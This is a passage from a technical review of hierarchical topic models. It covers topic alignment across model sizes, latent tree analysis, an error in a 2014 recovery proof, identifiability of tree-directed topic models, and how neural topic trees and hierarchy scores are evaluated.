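
With the smaller overlap, the best factorization fits the sports articles perfectly and does not fit the food articles at all. The first split then separates soccer from hockey, and no later split can create a sports branch. With 250 articles on each subject, the same overlap would give the right division, with an error of 450 instead of 500. The links therefore depend on how many articles the collection contains on each subject.

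A simulation by Gillis and colleagues shows that accurate leaves don't require a real tree above them. They generated pixels from six materials, each pixel at least 90% one material, with no nesting in how the materials were mixed. In the runs with outliers but uniform lighting, the algorithm put more than 95% of pixels in the right cluster up to a fairly high noise level. It reached those six clusters through a binary tree that the simulation did not contain. (Recursive tensor decomposition also works from the top down, but it does assume a generative tree.)

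### Matching topics across different values of K

Instead of splitting documents, an analyst can fit flat LDA with two topics, then three, then four, and compare the results. Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul (2021), in *Multiscale Analysis of Count Data through Topic Alignment*, link the topics of these models in a weighted graph. In the simpler of their two methods, the weight between topic $v$ in one model and topic $v'$ in another is

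$$w(v, v') = \sum_i \theta_{iv}\,\theta_{iv'},$$

where $\theta_{iv}$ is the share of topic $v$ in document $i$. Two topics have a strong link if the same documents use both heavily. The other method, transport alignment, also compares the topics' word distributions. It moves the total share of each topic from one model to the next at the lowest cost, and moving it between topics with different words costs more.

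Take 100 documents, each with a single topic: 30 on soccer, 20 on hockey and 50 on cooking. Suppose the two-topic model finds sports and cooking, and the three-topic model finds all three subjects. Sports then has links of weight 30 to soccer and 20 to hockey. It sends 60% of its weight to soccer, while soccer receives 100% of its weight from sports. Call these the out-share and the in-share. The authors compute three diagnostics from them:

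- **Paths:** Each topic in the largest model starts its own path. Working back to smaller models, each topic joins the path of the later topic with the highest sum of in-share and out-share. Sports joins the soccer path.
- **Coherence:** This is the average, over the other topics on the same path, of the smaller of the two shares. For sports it is 0.6, and for cooking it is 1. (It is unrelated to the coherence of a topic's top words.)
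- **Refinement:** This score is high if a topic's descendants have no other parent.

For a topic $v$ in a model with $m$ topics, where the largest model has $M$, refinement is

$$r(v) = \frac{m}{M-m}\sum_{m'=m+1}^{M}\ \sum_{v' \in V_{m'}} w_{\text{out}}(v,v')\,w_{\text{in}}(v,v').$$

Here $V_{m'}$ is the set of topics in the model with $m'$ topics. The score equals 1 if all links have the same weight and reaches its maximum, $m$, if $v$ is the only parent of each of its descendants. The paper's supplement gives the maximum as 1 because its proof drops the factor $m$. Sports scores 2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 2, the maximum. Fukuyama and colleagues interpret high refinement with low coherence as a sign that a topic mixes several more stable ones.

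That pattern can also arise without any subtopics. If a larger model split soccer into two topics with identical words, both would receive all their weight from soccer, and soccer's refinement would again reach its maximum.

### What the alignment simulations tested

To check whether alignment finds the right number of topics, Fukuyama and colleagues generated 200 data sets from flat LDA with five topics and fitted models with $K = 2$ to $10$ topics. The number of paths usually rose to five and stayed there. Transport alignment overestimated the number of topics more often, with up to eight paths at $K = 9$. Above $K = 5$, topics with low coherence and refinement appeared. The chance of picking the right $K$ grew with the number of samples.

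They compared these results with data that had no topics, where every sample had its own random distribution. In that data, the number of paths kept rising with $K$, coherence stayed near 0 and refinement stayed near 1. In data that mixed five topics with random background variation, the plateau at five became clearer as the background shrank. The diagnostics can therefore distinguish data with a few topics from data with none.

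Distinguishing nested topics from flat ones is harder. In the simulations with five flat topics, refinement was also high below $K = 5$, because a model with too few topics merges some of the true ones. The merged topics look like parents in the diagram, although the simulation had no hierarchy.

The simulation closest to real nesting modeled bacteria whose strains replace each other. Two of its five communities had two versions each, which differed in 230 of 1,000 species, and a sample could contain only one version of a community. In the published example, the five-topic model merged the versions, the six-topic model began to separate one pair, and the seven-topic model separated both. Perplexity, a standard measure of predictive fit, leveled off at five topics and did not reveal the extra versions. When the versions differed in fewer species, the models distinguished them less well. This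 is good evidence that alignment can reveal a real subdivision, but none of the simulations drew data from a topic tree or tested whether alignment recovers one.

Another analysis covered vaginal bacteria from 135 pregnant people. An older classification has four types dominated by different species of *Lactobacillus* and a fifth for everything else. With seven topics, the alignment had four *Lactobacillus* topics and three others, two of which divided further in models with more topics. The number of paths leveled off only slightly, at about 12. Hierarchical LDA, with its one-path rule, repeated much of the same content on different branches.

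### Trees that group words

*Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes hierarchical latent tree analysis, which groups words. The method records only whether each word occurs in a document, and uses a hidden yes-or-no variable to explain why some words occur together. In one collection, the hidden variable above "space", "nasa" and "orbit" is on for 5% of documents. "Space" occurs in 58% of those documents and in 4% of the rest. Each topic is a group of documents, and a document can belong fully to several topics.

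The algorithm starts a group with the two most strongly associated words and adds others one at a time. After each addition, it compares a model with one hidden variable for the group to a model with two, using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. If two variables are clearly better, the group is complete. In the example, "nasa", "space", "shuttle", "mission" and "moon" passed this test as one group until the algorithm added "lunar". It then closed the group without "moon", which it later grouped with "lunar". Once every word has a group, the algorithm treats the hidden variables as new data and repeats the process, layer by layer, until the top layer is small enough.

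There are proofs that such trees can be recovered, though under strong assumptions. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, assume that a tree really generated the data and that all variables have the same number of possible values. Every hidden variable must have at least three neighbours, and linked variables must be neither independent nor perfectly dependent. The distributions of pairs of observed variables then determine the tree. For yes-or-no variables, define the distance between $i$ and $j$ from their correlation $\rho_{ij}$:

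$$d_{ij} = -\log|\rho_{ij}|$$

Correlations multiply along a path in the tree, so distances add. Suppose "pitch" and "goal" depend on a soccer variable, and "puck" and "ice" on a hockey variable. Each word has correlation 0.8 with its variable, and the two variables have correlation 0.5. Words from the same sport then have correlation 0.64 and distance 0.45, while words from different sports have correlation 0.32 and distance 1.14. "Pitch" and "goal" are equally far from "puck" and equally far from "ice", which identifies them as siblings. "Pitch" and "puck" are not siblings, because "goal" is closer to "pitch" and "ice" is closer to "puck".

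The proof does not determine which hidden variable is the root of the tree. Chen and colleagues explain that moving the root to another hidden variable leaves the distribution of the words unchanged, so no data can show whether soccer is above or below hockey. The data do determine how many steps separate a hidden variable from the nearest words, and the algorithm uses that number as the variable's level. A sports variable whose only neighbours are soccer and hockey would not be identifiable, because a direct link between the two could replace it. Linking it to a third sport would make it identifiable.

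Ordinary text probably doesn't meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a latent tree generated text, so they fit the best tree they can find, without a guarantee of recovery. Each word can also appear on only one branch of their trees. They first turn phrases such as "neural network" and "social network" into single terms so that "network" can appear in several places. *A Novel Document Generation Process for Topic Detection* (2017) later proposed a way for these models to generate documents.

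On 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the method built five levels of hidden variables. It scored −754 on held-out documents, compared with −1,530 for the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process. The size of this lead is hard to interpret because one model assigns probabilities to lists of present and absent words and the other to sequences of words. The only adjustment reported was giving both models the yes-or-no data on which words were present.

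They also report higher topic coherence than competing methods in every case, but their table shows one exception. On newsgroup messages with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, hierarchical pachinko allocation scored −11.74, which is better than one version of their method (−12.00) and worse than the other (−11.66). They knew of no measure for the quality of a hierarchy and compared the trees by eye.

### When a split is evidence of nesting

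A model with $K+1$ topics has one more topic to use than a model with $K$, so something usually divides, whether or not the data are nested. (The same problem arises when sparse autoencoder latents split in larger dictionaries.) The cause of a split is easier to identify if the analyst repeats the fit in three ways:

| Cause of the split | Recurs with new random seeds | Recurs in new samples | Appears in data simulated from a flat model |
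|---|---|---|---|
| The search stopped at a poor solution | seldom | seldom | often, but not consistently |
| Chance patterns in one sample | often | seldom | often, but not consistently |
| Flat topics of unequal size or similarity | yes | yes | yes |
| Nested topics | yes | yes | less often or less strongly |

For example, a four-topic model of five equally common and equally distinct topics has to merge some of them. If it merges one pair, there are ten possible pairs, so models fitted to four independent samples would all merge the same pair only once in a thousand times. Such agreement would rule out five interchangeable topics. Stability is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a hierarchy, because two flat topics that share many words could also merge every time.

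A flat reference model addresses this. Fukuyama and colleagues suggest simulating new data from the LDA model with the most topics, aligning models fitted to those data, and comparing the diagnostics with the original ones. They propose this as a check on LDA's fit, but it can also be used to test for a hierarchy. The simulated soccer and hockey topics would keep their shared vocabulary, so they might still merge when $K$ is small. If they merge more consistently in the real data, they probably occur together in documents more often than flat LDA predicts. The comparison cannot rule out a hierarchy that consists only of shared vocabulary, because the simulated data would contain that hierarchy too.

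Resampling the documents takes less work than collecting new samples, but resamples overlap, so their results agree more than results from new samples would. *Nutrition-transition and intervention themes in publications explicitly focused on childhood obesity* repeated its matching of LDA topics to document clusters on 500 resamples. Its algorithm forced one-to-one matches, and the study warns that a match does not prove that the two groups are the same. Similarly, when a method must give every topic a parent, the assignment does not prove that the two topics are related.

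The published experiments cover only part of the table. Kuang and Park ran their method from 20 random starts on the smaller collections and 5 on the larger ones, but reported average scores rather than how often the same splits recurred. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and reported only how much the scores varied. The alignment simulations varied the data set but did not try different random seeds on the same data set, so they don't show whether instability comes from the search or from the sample.

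## Proofs that a topic tree can be recovered, 2014 to 2024

In 2014, Wang and colleagues stated a theorem that their top-down algorithm recovers the exact word distribution of every topic in a tree of mixture parents, given enough data. The proof contains an error, and a small counterexample shows that the theorem does not hold for every such tree. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, long documents can determine a tree of shared-vocabulary parents. Their result recovers which documents share which topics, but not an order from general to specific.

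### Splitting topics with pairs and triples of words

In the 2014 model, a document has a separate set of proportions for every topic that has children. Suppose the root has the children food and sports, and sports has the children soccer and hockey. An article has one set of proportions that divides its words between food and sports, and another that divides its sports words between soccer and hockey. Each set comes from its own Dirichlet distribution. To produce a word, the model starts at the root, picks a child at each step according to the article's proportions, and draws the word from the leaf it reaches. If the tree has only one layer below the root, the model is ordinary LDA.

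For LDA, Anandkumar and colleagues had shown how to compute linearly independent topics from the frequencies of word pairs and triples. Wang and colleagues warn that this is harder for a tree, because topics at several levels can account for the same frequencies. In their example, one could solve for three general topics and, separately, for six specific ones, but the results would not show which specific topics belong to which general ones, or guarantee that the two sets are related at all.

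Their algorithm, STROD, therefore works on one topic at a time:

1. Compute the frequencies of pairs and triples in the whole collection, and decompose them into the root's children.
2. For each child, estimate how much of every word count in every document belongs to it.
3. Use these partial counts to compute the child's own pair and triple frequencies, and decompose them into its children.
4. Repeat until every branch ends in a leaf.

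After a correction for the Dirichlet distribution, the pair frequencies should form a matrix with one independent direction per child. STROD keeps the strongest directions, one per child, and rewrites the triples in terms of them. With ten children, the resulting table of triples has a thousand entries, and STROD computes it without building the full table. A simple iteration then extracts the topics from the smaller table one by one.

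### An error in the pair frequencies

Let a topic have children $z$ with Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_z$, which sum to $\alpha_0$, and let $\phi_z(x)$ be the probability of word $x$ in child $z$. Wang and colleagues give the probability that two words from this topic in the same document are $x$ and then $y$ as

$$\sum_{z \neq z'} \frac{\alpha_z\alpha_{z'}}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)}\,\phi_z(x)\,\phi_{z'}(y) + \sum_z \frac{\alpha_z(\alpha_z+1)}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)}\,\phi_z(x)\,\phi_z(y).$$

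The last sum covers pairs in which both words come from the same child. It is correct if the child is a leaf, because two words from a leaf are drawn independently. If the child has children of its own, the two words are not independent, because both depend on how the document divides its words among those children. For example, an article whose first sports word is about soccer probably leans toward soccer, so its second sports word is more likely to be about soccer too.

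For example, let soccer consist only of "pitch" and hockey only of "puck", with Dirichlet parameters 1.5 and 0.5. On average, the sports words are 75% "pitch" and 25% "puck". The probabilities for two sports words from one article are:

| Two sports words | According to the equation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| pitch, pitch | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| pitch, puck | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| puck, pitch | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
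| puck, puck | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Now let food consist only of "recipe", and let both of the root's parameters be 1. The root has two children, so the corrected matrix should have two directions. It actually has three, with strengths (eigenvalues) of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.09. If the algorithm keeps the two strongest, it recovers food correctly but returns a sports topic with 89% "pitch" and 11% "puck". This calculation assumes unlimited data, so more documents would not correct the result. (The faster version of the algorithm picks its directions before the correction, which changes the size of the error but does not remove it.)

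The algorithm can also lose a topic entirely, not just distort it. If the parameters for soccer and hockey are both 0.1, most articles that mention sports are almost entirely about one of the two. The contrast between "pitch" and "puck" then has a strength of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the sports topic, so the algorithm keeps the contrast, discards sports and cannot recover it later.

The equation would be correct if every article divided its sports words in the same ratio, but soccer and hockey would then be impossible to separate. The algorithm needs that ratio to vary. Substituting the equation into the paper's formula for a child's pair frequencies leaves only $\phi_z(x)\,\phi_z(y)$, which describes a single topic with no subtopics. In practice, the algorithm uses observed frequencies, so it does find subtopics, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to be the right ones.

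The partial counts add a further error because STROD divides each word between the child topics in the same ratio in every document. If the food and sports topics are equally common and "season" is equally frequent in both, half the occurrences of "season" in an article entirely about sports count toward food.

### A tie between trees

A better algorithm could avoid these errors, but the theorem would still not hold for every tree. For example, suppose a tree has four leaves in two pairs, soccer with hockey and baking with grilling. If the root's two Dirichlet parameters are both 2 and all the parameters below it are 1, then by a standard property of the Dirichlet distribution, the shares of the four leaves follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

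As in flat LDA, the documents then contain no evidence about how to pair the leaves. A tree that pairs soccer with baking and hockey with grilling has different word distributions for its two parent topics but produces exactly the same documents, so no method can identify the correct parents.

This tie arises when each parent's parameter equals the sum of its children's parameters. With other values, two leaves under the same parent occur together more or less often than two leaves under different parents, so the documents contain evidence about the pairing. Recovery may well be possible in those cases, but it would need a new proof.

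Two parts of the theorem still hold. For a tree with one layer of topics below the root, it reduces to the known result for flat LDA. Its claim about revision also holds, because the algorithm computes each branch only from the topics above it. An analyst can therefore split sports into three subtopics instead of two without changing the topics under food. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2016) use this property in *Towards Interactive Construction of Topical Hierarchy*, where they propose letting people expand a branch or merge several. They argue that existing techniques do not consistently preserve the topics when someone changes the tree.

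### Repeatable trees

The 2014 experiments tested speed, consistency and readability. On 1.5 million biomedical abstracts, STROD built a tree with two levels below the root and five children per topic in 18 minutes, while the other methods took a day or more. To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues ran each method ten times on a sample of 10,000 documents and calculated how much the matched topics differed between runs:

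| Method | Computer science titles | Computer science abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical pachinko allocation | 5.58 | 5.72 | 5.89 |
| LDA, applied again to each part of the collection | 3.39 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Clustering of word pairs | 17.34 | 1.96 | 1.42 |
| STROD | 0.61 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

STROD was far more consistent across the ten runs than the others, especially on longer texts. All the runs used the same documents, so the result shows only that the algorithm's random starting points hardly matter. An algorithm can also repeat the same error in every run, as it would with the sports topic that is 89% "pitch".

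Three judges with computer science backgrounds then looked for a topic that did not belong under a given parent, or a phrase that did not belong to a given topic. STROD was among the best methods on both tasks. On the first task, it did better than repeated LDA, which is some evidence that its links make sense to readers. Wang and colleagues did not simulate documents from a known tree, so the experiments could not have exposed the error in the pair frequencies.

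The analyst also strongly influences the number of branches. STROD adds up the strengths of the directions, from the strongest down, until they reach a share of the total that the analyst chooses. A share of 0 leaves only the root, and a share of 1 gives every topic the maximum number of children. The paper suggests 0.7 to 0.9.

### Paths as polytopes with shared corners

Like hierarchical LDA, the tree-directed topic model of Chakraborty and colleagues gives each document one path through its tree, but here the tree is finite and each path has a fixed probability. The model draws the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution over the topics on that path.

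Each path in the tree has its own polytope, a flat-sided figure whose corners are the topics on that path, whereas flat LDA has a single simplex for all topics. If the soccer path consists of a root topic, sports and soccer, its documents lie in a triangle. The hockey documents lie in another triangle, which shares the edge between the root topic and sports. A baking triangle shares only the root corner with these two. The corners and edges that the polytopes share therefore reflect the structure of the tree, and the task is to recover the separate polytopes from a cloud of documents that covers all of them.

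Their main theorem guarantees this under the following conditions:

- **Every path has positive probability.**
- **Different paths lie in different flats.** A flat is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. If two polytopes have the same number of dimensions, they must not lie in the same flat.
- **No topic is redundant on its path.** On each path, no topic is a weighted average of the others.
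- **The proportions cover the whole path.** Their distribution must be continuous and give positive density to every mixture of the path's topics. It need not be a Dirichlet distribution.
- **Rival trees meet a condition too.** Any rival must either satisfy the first two conditions itself or have the same number of paths as the true tree.

If two trees satisfy these conditions and give documents of every length the same distribution, they have the same topics, path probabilities and sharing of topics between paths. The theorem does not require anchor words or linearly independent topics.

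The proof separates the polytopes one at a time. As a document gets longer, its word frequencies approach a point in its path's polytope. The proof starts with the polytope that has the fewest dimensions and considers only the documents in its flat. Any other polytope meets that flat in a region too thin to contain a positive share of its own documents, so almost all the documents in the flat belong to the chosen path. These documents determine the path's polytope and probability. The proof then removes them and repeats the process with the next polytope until none remain.

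The condition about flats excludes some natural trees. Suppose sports is exactly the average of its only children, soccer and hockey. The soccer and hockey triangles then lie side by side in one plane and form a larger triangle with corners at the root topic, soccer and hockey. If both paths are equally common and all proportions are equally likely, the documents fill the larger triangle evenly. Flat LDA with only those three topics gives the same distribution of documents, so the sports topic cannot be detected from them.

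The links can be ambiguous even if the shape of the tree and all the topics are known. Chakraborty and colleagues show this with four topics at the corners of a rectangle, which can be split into two triangles along either diagonal. The documents are the same in both cases, but the pair of topics that all documents can use is different. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, unrelated topics would almost never line up in this way, but a parent that is a mixture of its two children lines up with them by definition.

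### Reading the tree from its paths

Knowing the polytopes tells us which topics each path contains, but not their order along the path. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lemma that these sets are enough to determine the shape of the tree. The argument uses the number of paths on which each topic appears. In a tree with four leaves, the counts could be:

| Topic | Paths that contain it |
|---|---|
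| root topic | 4 |
| sports | 2 |
| food | 2 |
| soccer, hockey, baking, grilling | 1 each |

The topic on all four paths must be the root. Sports is on two of those paths, so it comes next on them, followed by soccer on one and hockey on the other. The same reasoning orders the paths that contain food. A parent is on every path that contains one of its children, so it is on at least as many paths as any child.

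The counts can be equal, however. If the root has only one child, both topics are on every path, so either could be the root. The same is true of any chain of single children, because its topics all lie on the same paths. The data determine which topics form the chain, but not their order. The order is unique if every non-leaf node has at least two children.

Reordering the topics in the chain does not change the distribution of documents, so more documents cannot determine the topics' order. In hierarchical LDA, only the prior can distinguish one order from another.

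The lemma assumes that some tree produced the sets, so it does not apply to subjects that overlap. Sports and medicine, for example, do not fit in a single tree if each occurs both with and without the other.

Even where the order is unique, a topic is "higher" only in the sense that more paths use it. On a hockey club's website, every article might draw on a hockey topic while only some draw on a topic about sports in general, so hockey would be the root and sports would be beneath it. This tree would be correct under the theorem, although a reader might expect the more general subject to be at the top.

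### How long the documents must be

The theorem requires that the two trees produce the same distribution for documents of every length. Different trees must therefore produce different distributions at some finite length, but that length could be 50 words for one pair of trees and 50,000 for another. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether a single minimum length is enough for every pair of trees. Three words per document can be enough for flat LDA, but that result depends on simplifying the pair and triple frequencies in a way that Chakraborty and colleagues could not easily reproduce for trees.

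They also study how fast the estimates improve with $D$ documents of $N$ words. For this, they assume that the shape of the tree and the Dirichlet parameter are known, that every path has $J$ topics, and that every topic gives every word at least some minimum probability. The last assumption excludes exact anchor words. If the Dirichlet parameter is at most 1, the error in the topics is at most of the order of

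$$\left[\log(\max(D,N))\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{1}{N}\right)\right]^{\frac{1}{2(J-1)}}.$$

The error is the greatest distance from any point in the true polytopes to the estimated ones, or from any point in the estimated polytopes to the true ones, whichever is larger. With three topics per path, halving the bound on this error requires about 16 times as many documents, each 16 times as long. With four topics per path, both factors rise to about 64.

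The bound is too loose to be useful for ordinary collections. Without its unknown constant, it comes to 0.44 for 100,000 documents of 300 words and three topics per path, while two topics can be at most 1.41 apart. With a million documents of the same length, it rises to 0.46. The distribution of the documents is much easier to estimate than the topics behind it. The error in the estimated distribution shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{D}$, even if the documents stay short.

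### Simulations with a known tree

Chakraborty and colleagues generated documents from two small trees and fitted the model with the correct tree supplied:

| | Smaller tree | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 | 7 |
| Paths | 2 | 4 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 10 | 30 |
| Documents | 200 to 5,000 | 400 to 4,000 |
| Words per document | 50 or 100 | 150 or 300 |

They repeated each setting 15 times. For both trees, the error in the topics shrank at close to $1/\sqrt{D}$, much faster than the bound. Longer documents clearly helped with the larger tree but not with the smaller one. They conjecture that $1/\sqrt{D}$ is the true rate once documents reach some minimum length, and that longer documents only reduce the constant in front of it.

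The arrangement of the topics was correct in every repetition, but only because the authors ran the sampler from eight starting points and kept the run with the highest likelihood. They show one run that got stuck for 10,000 rounds, in which the estimated topic closest to the true root was a leaf in the fitted tree. A measure of topic quality alone would hardly have detected this error, because each true topic still had an estimated topic close to it.

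The smaller tree can test only whether the root is recovered. Each of its two branches is a topic with a single child, so the order of parent and child is undetermined and the simulation could not have recovered it. The larger tree has two children under every parent, so it is the better test of whether levels are recovered.

Another simulation tested whether the data can reveal the shape of the tree. It drew 400 documents of 60 words from the smaller tree, fitted eight candidate trees to 280 of them, and scored the fits on the remaining 120. The true tree predicted best among the five candidates with five topics, which included a single path equivalent to flat LDA. Three larger trees that contained the true tree predicted about as well as it did, but they had paths with very low estimated probability. This suggests choosing a tree that predicts well and uses all its paths.

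The result is encouraging, but the test covered one small tree over ten repetitions. The paper leaves consistent estimation of the tree itself to future work.

### Soccer, hockey and world news

For a real collection, Chakraborty and colleagues chose 641 *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 in four categories: soccer, hockey, the Middle East and the Americas. They reduced the vocabulary to 500 words, with about 205 per article, and did not show the model the categories. They then fitted 25 trees and 11 flat LDA models. Some of the results were:

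| Model | Held-out log likelihood | Probability of the rarest path |
|---|---|---|
| Best flat LDA model | −374.0 | not applicable |
| Tree with seven topics | −364.0 | 14% |
| Chosen tree, 11 topics | −353.9 | 14% |
| Tree with the best score | −348.9 | 2% |

All but one of the trees scored better than every LDA model. The paper labels the scores as log likelihoods per document, but they seem too high for that. With 205 words per article, a value of −364 would mean an average probability of about 17% per word, which is hard to believe for a vocabulary of 500. If the scale is the same for all models, the ranking still shows that several polytopes fit these articles better than one. The trees were compared only with flat LDA, so the improvement could come from dividing the articles into groups, whether or not the groups form a tree.

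The selection procedure first removed trees with a path of 10% or less, then trees whose topics or paths were not well separated. It then selected the tree with the higher likelihood from the two that remained.

In the chosen tree, the root holds general words, and the two topics below it are sports and world news. Two of the four paths go through sports, one for soccer and one for hockey, and the other two go through world news.

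On each of the four paths, the second-lowest topic has only one child. According to the paper, the two lowest topics on each path are therefore interchangeable, so the model cannot determine which is the parent. This affects eight of the 11 topics.

The sports topic mostly contains words common to both sports, but it includes "real" and "madrid", from the name of a soccer club. "Goal", "game" and "score" appear on both the soccer and hockey paths, though the authors say these words would ideally have more probability in the parent topic. A topic about the change of president in Brazil shares a path with one about Israel and Gaza. The authors suggest the link comes from "she", "her" and "woman", since Brazil's outgoing president was a woman and many of the Gaza articles were about Palestinian women. Topics can therefore share a path because they have words in common, even if their subjects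 are unrelated.

The seven-topic tree looks more sensible than the larger one because its four paths largely match the four news categories, with sports above soccer and hockey. But it did not pass the paper's selection rules, and the authors included it because its shape matched what they already knew about the categories. Unlike the larger tree, it also has no clear topic for the war in Iraq.

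## Neural and hyperbolic topic trees and how hierarchies are scored, 2009 to 2026

Gibbs sampling is very slow at fitting topic trees to large collections, so in 2020 researchers began fitting the trees with neural networks. They rank the resulting trees mostly by scores computed from each topic's most probable words. Several of these scores are higher for one kind of parent topic than another, even when both fit the documents equally well.

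### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, had people judge whether topics make sense. In the word intrusion task, a worker sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The topic's score is the share of eight workers who find the intruder. One political topic scored badly because its top words included "taxis", which seven of the eight workers picked. In a second task, topic intrusion, a worker sees a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, and has to find the one to which the model gives a low probability for that document.

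They tested LDA, the correlated topic model and an older model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model usually predicted held-out text best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave a held-out word about 4% more probability than LDA did. But its topics did worst with the workers. Across the fitted models, better prediction tended to go with lower agreement between the model and the workers.

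Chang and colleagues suggest one reason for this. When topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot. The same problem arises in trees, since "puck" stands out less among soccer words than "flour" does. A low score can therefore mean that two topics are related, as neighboring topics in a tree should be.

### Coherence scores

Human judges are slow and cost money, so most papers use a formula instead. The usual one is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

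$$\text{NPMI}(u,v) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(u,v)}{P(u)P(v)}}{-\log P(u,v)}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the probability that a document contains the word $u$, and $P(u,v)$ is the probability that it contains both words. Some versions count short stretches of text instead of whole documents. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose half the documents contain "team", a quarter contain "pitch", and every document with "pitch" also contains "team". The NPMI of the pair is then log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words.

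Isonuma, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Tree-Structured Neural Topic Model*, preferred NPMI to held-out probability because earlier work had found that it closely matched how people rank topics. But when Alexander Hoyle and co-authors compared classical and neural topic models in 2021, one model scored best on automated coherence while human judges found no winner. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) cites similar findings by Doogan and co-authors, who argue that a topic's words should be judged by how well they describe the topic's documents.

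### Scores for the tree itself

Coherence ignores the links between topics. In 2012, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Modeling Topic Hierarchies with the Recursive Chinese Restaurant Process*, proposed two measures for the hierarchy, specialization and affinity. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Tree-Structured Topic Modeling with Nonparametric Neural Variational Inference*, added cross-level coherence and overlap:

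| Score | How to compute it | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| Topic specialization | one minus the cosine similarity between a topic's word distribution and the whole collection's | rises from the root to the leaves |
| Hierarchical affinity | average cosine similarity of a parent to its own children, and to other parents' children | high for its own children, low for the others |
| Cross-level coherence | average NPMI between a parent's top words and a child's, leaving out words they share | high |
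| Overlap | fraction of top words that a parent and child share | low |

In a small example that shows what raises these scores, soccer, hockey, baking and grilling are equally common subjects. In every sports article, 60% of the words come from a general sports vocabulary, which is 60% "team" and 40% "season". The other 40% of the article is "pitch" for soccer or "puck" for hockey. Food articles have the same proportions, with "recipe" in place of "team", the same "season", and "flour" for baking or "charcoal" for grilling as the specific word.

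Because these shares are fixed, a tree with shared-vocabulary parents and a tree with mixture parents fit the articles equally well. In the mixture tree, soccer gives "team", "season" and "pitch" the probabilities 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. Sports, the average of soccer and hockey, gives "team", "season", "pitch" and "puck" the probabilities 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.36^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.20 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{0.2672}\,\sqrt{0.3472}} \approx 0.88.$$

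Sports and baking have only "season" in common, so their similarity is 0.19. In the other tree, sports contains only "team" and "season" while soccer contains only "pitch", so their similarity is zero. If articles are long enough to include every word available to them, the scores are:

| | Shared-vocabulary parents | Mixture parents |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity, own children | 0 | 0.88 |
| Affinity, other parents' children | 0 | 0.19 |
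| Overlap of the top two words | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cross-level coherence | 0.25 | 0 |
| Specialization, parent | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Specialization, child | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Both trees pass the specialization test, but the tree with mixture parents scores better on affinity and the one with shared-vocabulary parents scores better on overlap. Which tree ranks higher therefore depends on the choice between affinity and overlap, even though no document could distinguish the two trees.

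A tree with the wrong links can also easily have high affinity. If the mixture tree keeps the same four leaves but pairs soccer with baking and hockey with grilling, each parent has a similarity of 0.76 to its own children and 0.46 to the others. The gap is smaller than with the sensible pairing, but the tree still passes because each parent is an average of its children and therefore resembles them, whichever topics are paired.

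Fitted models show the same conflict between scores. On 20 Newsgroups, Chen and colleagues report these results for hierarchical LDA and for the model of Kim and colleagues, in which a document can draw on every topic in the tree:

| | Affinity, own children | Affinity, other parents' children | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical LDA | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| Recursive Chinese restaurant process | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.404 |

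On Reuters articles, parent topics in hierarchical LDA were slightly more similar to other parents' children (0.10) than to their own (0.07). This is weak evidence that the links are wrong, because parents that hold shared vocabulary should have low affinity with their children anyway.

### Trees from neural networks

The tree-structured neural topic model of Isonuma and colleagues replaces slow sampling with a network that reads a document's word counts and produces a short vector $x$. Every node $k$ has a vector $h_k$, computed from its parent's vector and that of the sibling before it. The fraction of the remaining stick that node $k$ takes is

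$$\nu_k = \text{sigmoid}(h_k^\top x),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The stick-breaking is otherwise as in hierarchical LDA, except that each word gets its own path, so a document can use the whole tree. Because the vectors follow a recursive rule, the network can produce one for any new node. During training, the algorithm adds a child to a topic that supplies more than 5% of all words and removes branches that supply less than 5%.

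The model's design accounts for part of the order from general to specific topics. The model scores every word for each topic and divides the scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. The temperature is 10 at the root, about 3.2 at the second level and about 2.2 at the third. A word that scores 10 points more than another is 2.7 times as probable at the root, 24 times at the second level and 104 times at the third. By default, this makes topics broader near the root, which is the pattern specialization measures, though training can counteract it by changing the scores.

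On newsgroup messages, the neural model's topics had an average coherence of 0.220, compared with 0.198 for hierarchical LDA. On reviews of laptop bags, the figures were 0.121 and 0.112. With 32,000 reviews, the neural model trained about 15 times faster. Hierarchical LDA had much better perplexity, 681 compared with 886 on the newsgroups (lower is better). The researchers caution that perplexity is difficult to compare here because the neural model's figure is an upper bound. They also chose each model's hyperparameters by perplexity, so the coherence scores may not show either model at its best.

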